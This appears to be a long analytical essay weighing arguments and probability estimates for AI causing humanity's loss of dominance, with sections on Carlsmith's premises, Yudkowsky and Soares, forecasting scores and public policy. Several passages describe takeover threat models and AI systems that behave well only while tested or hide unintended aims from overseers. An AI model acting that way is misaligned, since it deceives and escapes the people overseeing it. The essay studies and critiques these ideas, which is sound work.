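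AI-assisted research could explain the break, but so could something more ordinary. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The bend in the line coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog of improvements, and it will flatten when the backlog is gone. Forecasters who extended the new line would then repeat the mistake of those who extended the old one in January.

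Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The capability indices, which do reflect that stage, show no matching break. METR researchers offered a possible reason on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, so two models that predict text equally well may differ in what they can achieve when they can reason at length. Until someone tests this, a forecaster who starts from loss and one who starts from the indices will disagree about how much AI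 progress sped up in 2026.

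## The case that humanity's loss of dominance can be argued without dates

It can be much safer to predict an outcome than to predict how or when it will happen. When a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, nobody can predict the moves or the length of the game, but almost anyone can predict the winner. Some people think it is similarly predictable that humanity would lose a contest with sufficiently capable AI, so it matters little to them which doubling time is right.

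Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think one prediction about superhuman AI is easy: by default, whoever builds it will lose control of it. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with a melting ice cube, where physicists can't calculate which path the molecules will take but know where almost all the paths lead.

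Quirk fairly objects that this comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law. Physicists know that the ice melts because there are vastly more ways to arrange the molecules as water than as a crystal, and people have watched it happen countless times. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI take over, so the prediction is only as strong as the argument that almost all paths lead there.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

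Their claim is conditional and includes no date. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes it as applying to artificial superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". It would not cover an AI built after a breakthrough in understanding how such systems work.

The argument starts from how companies make modern AI. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing the system line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and work out what the system will aim at, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as grown, not crafted.

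Training on long, difficult tasks produces systems that behave as though they want things. A system that tries another approach when the first fails will complete more tasks than one that gives up, so training strengthens persistence whether or not the engineers intended it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with aims that differ from the intended ones, and their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped them survive long enough to do so. Their descendants invented contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution was selecting for would not have predicted either invention.

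A superintelligence with strange aims would have little reason to keep people around, even if it did not hate them. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and people use all three. People might also try to switch the system off or build a rival to it.

The last step in the argument is that the superintelligence would win, and that humanity would get only one try at preventing this. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a system too weak to take over provides limited evidence about one that is strong enough, and nobody could correct the mistake after a takeover.

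Loss of dominance is a weaker claim than the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a superintelligence took control and then spared everyone, they would be wrong about the deaths, but humanity would still have lost its dominance.

The argument depends heavily on the step about aims. Counting possible aims, as with the ice cube, doesn't settle that step, because developers don't pick aims at random, even though very few of the aims a mind could have require thriving humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about the common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. People control many aspects of how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

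The best reply is that developers control only the behaviour they can observe. As Carlsmith notes, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid lies that would be detected. A system that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence about those aims than it seems. This makes unintended aims hard to rule out, but it doesn't show that they are nearly certain.

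Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. (They have a stake in this, since critics tell them that their company's work will destroy the world.) An argument without a date is hard to refute because its prediction can never be overdue. But some of its steps have consequences that people can check now. If training often produces unintended aims, existing systems should show signs of it, and they do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, mention Google DeepMind's list of almost 100 failures of alignment, the attempt to make an AI's aims match what people want.

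The jump from these failures to a takeover remains untested. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's case to try out a method for checking safety arguments. They found that the kind of support available depends on the degree of uncertainty. Engineers can rely on direct measurements for a well-understood system, but for the least understood systems they may have only structural and theoretical arguments, which themselves need some connection to fact.

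### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the worry into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would allow them to do.

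Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 so that readers would picture events they might live to see, but he noted that the main arguments do not depend on a deadline. The probability he gives each premise assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
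| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
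| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain the problem even then |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Multiplying only the first five gives 5.4%, the estimated probability that humanity permanently loses dominance by 2070.

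Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's steps, Carlsmith's premises do not assume that AI will suddenly leap ahead or that a single system will take over. Many competing AI systems could together push people aside, just as humans dominate chimpanzees without any single human ruling them. In a shorter version of the report, Carlsmith describes building such AI as creating "something akin to a second advanced species".

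*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, adds the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system would need this knowledge in order to behave well only while people are testing it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress alone can't account for the change, because even if the first premise were certain, the original numbers for the others would give only 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps Carlsmith's other original numbers gets 9.9%.

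The date therefore matters less here than in a forecast of AGI, because it mostly affects one premise. But the other premises also depend somewhat on timing. Carlsmith expects rapid progress to leave less time for corrections, which would make the fourth and fifth premises more likely.

The product is also very sensitive to small differences in confidence. Putting every premise at 90% gives 53%, while 70% gives 12% and 50% gives 1.6%. Two people who both call each premise "plausible" could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of more than thirty. When Carlsmith tried low and high numbers for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

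### Whether splitting the claim lowers the answer

Yudkowsky calls one mistake in arguments like this the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so splitting a claim into more steps lowers the total probability they give it. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step will put the same claim below even odds if it is split into seven steps, and at most 12% if it is split into twenty.

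People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and all earlier warnings have failed to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably estimate too low a probability. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

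Carlsmith responds that a shorter argument can hide the same steps. A single estimate, such as a 30% chance of takeover, still depends on someone building the AI, its aims going wrong and nobody managing to stop it. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to the result from the original six premises, but the check is weak because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of those six. It would be more convincing if people who had never seen the long version assigned the probabilities.

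### Listing the ways humanity could survive

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If alignment succeeds, powerful AI systems exist but have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. If oversight succeeds, some systems do have such a goal, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

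Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

| Type of reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
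| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

This shifts the burden of proof. A sceptic can usually find a weak link in a story of doom, but here the sceptic has to explain how humanity survives. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, that person must also think there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would succeed if neither plateau happened. Cappelen and colleagues think that is a lot of confidence to have in methods with serious known problems, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

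The arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's, though. The failure of each way to survive is a premise in the argument for doom, so adding a fifth way would lower the estimated risk, just as adding a seventh premise would lower Carlsmith's. The estimate would instead rise with each addition if one listed separate routes to catastrophe and asked how likely humanity is to avoid them all. With six independent routes that each have a 10% chance, the total risk is 47%. An accurate model would probably combine both structures, because AI could go wrong in many ways and most of those ways involve several steps.

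Cappelen and colleagues also count as survival some outcomes in which humanity loses dominance, such as AI systems taking over the world's governments but otherwise leaving people to flourish. So even a reader who accepts their numbers should put the chance of losing dominance higher than the table does.

Their strongest argument for a conclusion without dates is that small risks add up over the next few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years. If dangerous AI remains possible and nothing reduces the yearly risk, it hardly matters when the danger begins.

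But the yearly risk might fall. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that periods of safety and danger will alternate, because new capabilities can exceed what existing safeguards can handle, and because developers will use any extra margin of safety to build something more powerful. They make a good case that this would happen for a while. It is much harder to judge whether it would continue for thousands of years, since a civilisation with very capable and trustworthy AI might stop needing to take such risks.

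### Distributions in place of single numbers

Bates, a health economist, argued that multiplying single numbers hides how unsure people are about each one. Bates collected answers to a version of Carlsmith's questions from 42 people, recruited from online communities interested in AI risk. This version assumed that someone would invent AGI, had no 2070 deadline and left out deliberate misuse. A computer then drew one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

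Slightly more than half of the simulated results were below 3%, while about one in twenty exceeded 50%. The results are lopsided because each one is the product of several answers. If one answer is 5%, the product can't exceed 5%, even if every other answer is 100%. Bates gave a headline estimate of 1.6% and concluded that we most likely live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%, six times as high, and is the relevant figure for most decisions.

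To see why, suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk of catastrophe and one with a 50% risk. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of about 9%. But because the worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of catastrophe is the simple average of 1% and 50%, which is 25.5%. The geometric mean is therefore the wrong way to average over worlds that might each be real, though it can be a good way to combine several experts' opinions about one quantity.

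Bates's method also mixes different people's answers, so it loses any link between one person's answers to different questions. If one forecaster answers 50% to all six of Carlsmith's questions and another answers 90%, multiplying each person's answers gives 1.6% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks between the two forecasters at random for each question, the mean falls to 12%. That would make sense only if being right about one step had no bearing on being right about the next. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

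The spread still matters for deciding what to find out. Bates compares the problem to a house that a bad electrician may have wired. If so, the chance of fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, rather than average the two and buy insurance for a middling risk. By Bates's analysis, the most useful thing to learn about AI is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over.

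### Doubt about the argument itself

Every figure so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when it may not be. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

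P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and the risk would be 5% if it did. The case where the calculation is sound adds about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The total is about 0.05%, five hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

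Errors in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. So when someone calculates that the risk from AI is negligible, we should mostly ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. Suppose an argument of this kind implies a 95% risk but has a 40% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%.

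Modest doubts about a careful argument can add up to a 40% chance of error. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. Someone might be 80% sure that the general theory of how capable agents pursue power is right and, if it is, 75% sure that it describes the systems companies will build. The argument involves hardly any calculation, so the chance that it is sound is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

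With that much doubt, a stronger conclusion from the argument can't raise the total much. Even if the argument implied certain doom, the total would be only 62%. Anyone defending a figure above 90% has to show that almost nobody could reasonably doubt the theory or its application, and Yudkowsky and Soares's analogies don't show that.

The risk remains substantial despite this doubt. A reader who gives the argument only a 30% chance of being sound still ends up with a 32% risk. The estimate also depends on the risk assumed if the argument is unsound, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Raising that assumed risk from 5% to 30% would raise the overall estimate from 59% to 69%.

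Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces this kind of doubt, since both would have to fail. Carlsmith's argument is only partly independent of Yudkowsky and Soares's, because both rely on the claim that capable planners with almost any goal have reason to gain power. If that claim isn't true of real AI systems, both arguments are weaker.

### Selection and imprecise concepts

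Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argues that the chance of error is large, partly because people who find the case for AI risk convincing may spend years improving it, while people who find it silly work on something else. A newcomer then meets a polished case and improvised objections, and would do so even if the case were wrong. Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this to Christian apologetics, where believers have prepared an answer to every common objection and few unbelievers have studied those answers.

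Carlsmith accepts part of this, saying that the people he mostly discusses AI with are heavily selected for being worried about it. But this selection does not show whether they are right. Biologists have also prepared better answers than creationists have, and the biologists are right. The imbalance is a reason to trust the apparent strength of the case less and to look harder for good critics. Some critics are now answering the case. Barnett and colleagues chose the book because it was the closest thing to a standard case that they could answer.

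Sempere's other main worry is that long chains of reasoning fail when their concepts are imprecise. For example, a tax on the value of land in theory distorts no decisions, because nobody can make more land, and many people find this reasoning airtight. In practice, someone has to measure what the bare land is worth, and that can introduce inefficiency. "Goal", "power" and "alignment" may be imprecise in a similar way. Some of the early arguments were about an AI that reasons from explicit goals to a plan, and Sempere isn't sure which of them apply to systems that companies train on large amounts of data.

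This also weakens confident reassurance, because anyone who says that people will keep AI "under control" needs a concept at least as slippery. Sempere objects to the certainty rather than the concern, and thinks estimates of 70% or 80% are probably wrong. Sempere's own estimate is around 10%, close to Carlsmith's revised one.

The objection is strongest against arguments about arbitrarily capable AI. Such an AI may be dangerous, but people will build many weaker ones first. Sempere expects the dangers to show up early in milder forms, which would give people a chance to respond.

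Carlsmith also expects such warnings but doubts that they would be enough. A quick fix may correct the behaviour people noticed without changing the aims behind it. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people would catch, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. Companies that know the risk may continue anyway for fear of falling behind. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, which is still getting worse although governments have had decades of warning. But Carlsmith also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much, so the historical record doesn't support a confident answer either way.

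### Growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes a different part of the case, the assumption that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that computing runs into physical limits, and that new ideas become harder to find, a difficulty the AI Futures Model also includes. For example, keeping microchips improving at their long-term rate now takes far more researchers than it did in the 1970s.

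In an invented example, each doubling of an AI's ability makes it twice as fast at research, but each new doubling takes three times as much research as the last. Every doubling then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and growth slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much research, the wait shrinks by a quarter each time, and any number of doublings would take less than four times as long as the first. Whether growth speeds up or slows depends on which of the two effects is larger. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled suggests that AI's help has recently outweighed the growing difficulty, at least for well-specified tasks, but it can't show that this will continue.

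Thorstad's objection is effective against anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as the default. But humanity's loss of dominance may not require one. Carlsmith's premises require only AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be enough if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. Slow growth in AI ability would also only delay the loss of dominance if nothing else changed.

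Slow growth would, however, probably give people more time to study each generation of AI before the next arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that there would still be a first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that people would still have to get that one right. But by then people would have years of experience with systems only slightly weaker, and anyone who claims this experience would not help needs a separate argument for that.

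## The case against using risk probabilities in public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on risk percentages like Carlsmith's at all. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Percentages usually come from some reliable method, they argue, so people trust a percentage more than a verbal warning even when both are guesses. They don't claim that the risk is zero, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing.

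Such numbers are now widely repeated. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Tom's Hardware put the figure in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that the number makes a wild claim sound scientific. But Shendruk also restated it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", although a decade from 2026 ends in 2036. If anything, the error supports the objection, since Shendruk kept the 10% but changed the date.

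### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a risk probability in only three ways: pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. They have to choose a reference class, such as drivers of a certain age in a certain city, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and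 Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, the two things a forecaster most needs to know. They accept that the difference is one of degree, since no event has a perfect reference class, but AI extinction is much less like its closest precedents than a euro exit is.

Theory can make up for missing cases, and asteroids are their example. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. In an invented example, impacts of a certain size happen once a century, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. Impacts a million times as energetic are then 8⁶, or about 260,000, times rarer, so they happen about once in 26 million years. Scientists have also used data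 from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin global agriculture. Combining that estimate with the frequency of impacts of that size gives the odds of such a catastrophe.

Researchers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from small ones, but AI risk has no equivalent method. Models such as Cotra's biological anchors derive dates for transformative AI from assumptions about the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the models don't address loss of control. The formula from Ord and colleagues allows for the chance that a model is wrong, but someone still has to supply the probability that it is wrong and the probability of catastrophe if it is. No model can calculate those two numbers about itself,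 so the final figure always includes a guess.

That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts at the 75th percentile put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the figure from superforecasters at the 25th percentile. The forecasters' written reasons included scenarios such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make one person's hunch better than another's.

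A commenter on the essay argued that AI risk forecasts also lack a natural baseline. An asteroid forecast can assume that nobody tries to divert the asteroid, and a climate forecast can assume that nobody cuts emissions. But companies have to make AI systems controllable in order to sell them, so a world where nobody works on safety will never exist. Two forecasters who both say 10% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work. I think this is a more practical problem for officials than the hundredfold spread, though forecasters could reduce it by giving one probability with a given policy and another without it.

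### Why a track record may not expose an overestimate

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor, e. If e is 1%, G says 1% for an event with a true chance of one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and the thought experiment asks how many forecasts it would take to notice.

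Under the Brier score, the average penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the error. G therefore incurs no penalty on events above the floor e, and an average penalty of (e − q)² on an event whose true probability q is below it. Averaged over all events, the penalty is the integral of (e − q)² from 0 to e, which is e³/3. At a floor of 1%, that is about 0.0000003.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs takes an infinite loss. Here G's average loss is about e²/4, or 0.000025.

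Random variation in scores can hide gaps this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For that to be smaller than the gap, N has to grow in proportion to one over the gap squared. Under the logarithmic score, where the gap is proportional to e², this requires about 1/e⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when e is 1%. Under the Brier score, where the gap is proportional to e³, it requires about 1/e⁶, or a trillion for the same e. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare events from the record.

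The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, and that assumption causes most of the difficulty. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on everything above the floor, so the luck in those scores cancels out. The table shows roughly how many forecasts are needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, again with a 1% floor.

| What the two forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
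|---|---|---|
| Different events of all kinds | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events of all kinds | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same events, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The top row differs from 1/e⁴ and 1/e⁶ because it includes the constants. In the bottom row, about five of every thousand events will happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. Larger overestimates show up after fewer events. For example, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

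Tournament organisers could catch this kind of overestimate by asking every forecaster the same few hundred questions about rare events. But they couldn't show that skill at forecasting bank failures or dam collapses carries over to forecasting human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make that point separately, using the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces that aliens will land within a year. It is the stronger of their two objections, and it doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

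They also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. They extend the kind of selection that Sempere describes to forecasters, arguing that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score pushes an unsure forecaster towards the upper end of the range. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by saying about 5%. The scoring argument is weak, because 5% is the mean of the two possibilities and, as with Bates's simulations, most decisions need the mean.

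### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must justify the risk estimates they act on because they can force people to comply. A tipster who publishes unreliable odds on the Kentucky Derby does little harm and owes nobody an explanation, since bettors can ignore the odds. The argument's premise is that when a belief is open to reasonable dispute, a liberal state shouldn't use it as grounds for restricting anyone. Political philosophers discuss similar requirements as "public reason".

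Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a ban would place a heavy burden on some companies and researchers and none on others. An official who imposed it would have to explain to those affected why the danger justified the burden, and "a forecaster put it at 10%" is not an explanation if the forecaster can't give one either. The explanation has to be better when the burden is heavier and more uneven.

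The premise does not apply to private decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, describes joining the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers is very unsure how large the risk is but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. (This treats 0.1% as 0.1 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth would save about 800,000.) Gowers can spend time on this work even if nobody else accepts the calculation. But if a government used the same calculation to justify closing a laboratory, the owners, among others, would need to have reason to accept it.

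The premise also rules out more than policies based on percentages. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs no percentage, but reasonable people reject it too, so a state that followed the premise strictly couldn't ban superintelligence on the basis of that argument either. The objection is to coercion based on disputed beliefs, so removing the numbers would not answer it.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can also use the premise to argue for restriction. A government that lets companies continue exposes that person to a danger because of the equally disputed belief that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants the restriction. That position is familiar in liberal politics, but it is a further premise, and it is less obvious when the people left free to act may harm everyone else.

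### Milestone forecasts and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use some forecasts. Researchers can score, within a few years, predictions about benchmarks, jobs or military spending, so a good record on such questions is evidence of skill at similar ones. Mistaken forecasts also do less harm when governments use them to prepare for job losses than when they use them to halt AI development.

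Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even forecasts of AI capabilities depend on how the question defines its terms. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams was weak evidence even of AI's ability to replace workers.

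For existential risk, they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their longer 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, develops this approach and compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the essay's recommendations as four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defences require, taking measures that help however AI develops, and taking measures that assume AI stays under human control. The last kind is hard to reconcile with the aim of suiting a range of estimates, because it helps least if AI escapes human control, the outcome that worries people most.

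In a September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". They concede that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the world of 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology, but say it got the social effects wrong. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, ask for a concrete picture of 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor decline. They would rather measure the present better first, since people still disagree about observable facts such as how fast AI is spreading.

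Narayanan and Kapoor have nevertheless made a few firm predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, lists predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, such misses should count against their view of AI.

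### Probabilities for events without precedent

Forecasters can cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as good evidence that their methods can handle unprecedented events, since they had few comparable Russian invasions to consult. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after several commentators had told readers not to expect it. The forecasts gave officials a usable signal that was easy to track from week to week.

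Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example. The forecasters had evidence to work from, because historians have studied the causes of wars for centuries and troops were visibly gathering at the border. One correct forecast at 70% also proves little about the method. The example does refute the claim that a one-off event can't have a meaningful probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that claim. They say they largely agree with Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, who has defended probabilities for unique events. They object on empirical grounds that AI risk forecasts lack good support, which better evidence could in theory change.

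A second defence of numbers, that the alternative is usually a vague word, is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. When a CIA veteran asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible" is similarly vague, since one person may take it to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion.

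Numbers also let people catch inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid at 1%. The attack then happens, and the sceptic raises the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. Those figures can't all be right, because the first two imply that the chance of extinction given the attack is at most one in ten thousand (one in a million divided by 1%). Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had gone from "negligible" to "worrying".

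Governments also have to divide money among risks such as asteroids, climate change, pandemics and AI, and the best-understood risk is not always the largest. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments must set priorities, and observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Giving alien invasions a low priority is a judgement about how likely they are, and leaving out the number only makes that judgement harder to criticise.

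However, stating a risk as a number sometimes fails to communicate anything. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They argue that experts put a percentage on a vague fear, and that officials then take only the vague fear from it.

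### A probability and the confidence behind it

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how governments handle uncertainty, separate the probability of an event from the confidence behind that probability, which lets forecasters give a number without overselling it. Two forecasts of 10% can deserve very different responses if confidence in them differs. The two define confidence by how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite their work and judge that forecasts of AI extinction rest on poor evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk differ widely.

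Suppose an official is told that two dams each have a 10% chance of failing within ten years. The first figure comes from the records of a thousand similar dams, and further study will not change it much. The second comes from an engineer who has seen only a photograph of the dam, and an inspection might move it to 1% or 60%. The official should probably start repairing the first dam and send an inspector to the second. But weak evidence is no reason to assume that the second dam is safe, and if an inspection would take nine years, the official may have to act without one.

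AI is closer to the second dam, and on this reading low confidence is mostly a reason for research and for measures that are easy to reverse. It is also a reason to give officials a range and an explanation of it, as well as the central number. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence. They go further only in concluding that governments should then reject restrictions on AI development.

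### Doubt about low estimates

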